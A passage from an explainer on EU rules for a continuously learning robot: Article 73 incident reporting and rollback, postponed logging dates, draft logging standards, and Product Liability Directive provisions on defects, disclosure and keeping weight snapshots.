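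Rollback fits the wording of the rule more closely than ordinary learning does. Under Article 73(6), the provider's investigation "shall include" a risk assessment and corrective action. Replacing the robot's policy with an older version is a corrective action that alters the system. If the provider does this before copying the acting policy and before informing the authorities, it runs a real risk of breaking the rule. A complete, sealed copy greatly weakens the objection, because investigators can evaluate the copy, but the text does not allow the provider to make a copy instead of informing the authorities.

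The provider can avoid most of this uncertainty by freezing the learning, preserving the state in the order described earlier, and sending an early report. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, which could also list any planned changes to the robot. If safety requires switching to another controller immediately, the provider should do so and record why.

For AI in medical devices, Article 73 limits reporting to infringements of fundamental rights, so a death caused by such a device falls outside this procedure and comes under the medical device rules. A similar limit applies to some other systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties.

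### Dates, guidance and standards

The duty to report came into force before the duty to log. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reports. Article 12, which requires logging, was due to apply to many systems on the same day, but the EU postponed it in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus.

| Rule | Date on which it applies |
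|---|---|
| Article 73, incident reports and alteration | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 12, event logs for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 12, event logs for products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| New Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 |

For 16 months or more, a provider may therefore have to investigate an incident involving a system that was not required to keep a log. Even that duty is uncertain, because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is in the same chapter as Article 12. If the postponement also covers the definition, a provider could argue that no system is subject to the reporting duty yet, though it would be unwise to rely on that argument after an injury.

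The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed this date and issued a draft on 26 September, with comments open until 7 November. Providers should treat the draft as provisional unless the Commission has since issued a final version.

Two technical standards should add detail on logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI system logs, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that also covers transparency and human oversight. Both were still drafts at the end of 2025. Such standards are voluntary, so neither can by itself oblige a manufacturer to save weights. If the Commission formally recognises the European standard, a manufacturer that follows it will be presumed to meet the matching parts of the Act. For logs, that part is Article 12, which requires events to be recorded. A log built to either standard may therefore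 not contain enough to recover the acting policy.

### Liability for products that keep learning

The new Product Liability Directive gives manufacturers a more direct reason to keep snapshots. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. To claim compensation, injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A worker injured by the inspection robot could claim, but the plant's owner could not claim for damage to the scaffold, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes.

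A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. The directive's recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software within its control, including updates. Whether learning on a customer's machine is within the manufacturer's control may depend on who can change or stop it.

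The directive also lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to rebut this.

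The text doesn't clearly penalize a manufacturer whose controller overwrote its earlier weights, because weights that no longer exist are not at anyone's disposal. The loss can still count against the manufacturer. If technical complexity makes a claimant's proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely, the court can presume that defect or link. A manufacturer without a snapshot would then have little evidence to rebut the presumption. National courts will have to decide how broadly these rules apply.

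A claimant usually has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the responsible company, and the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on sale. Under the recitals, a product that changes substantially through continuous learning counts as newly placed on the market at the time of the change, which can restart the ten years. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is far too short for such claims. Saving the robot's 10,000 weights every ten seconds during one eight-hour shift a day would produce about 420 GB in ten years, which fits on one ordinary hard disk.
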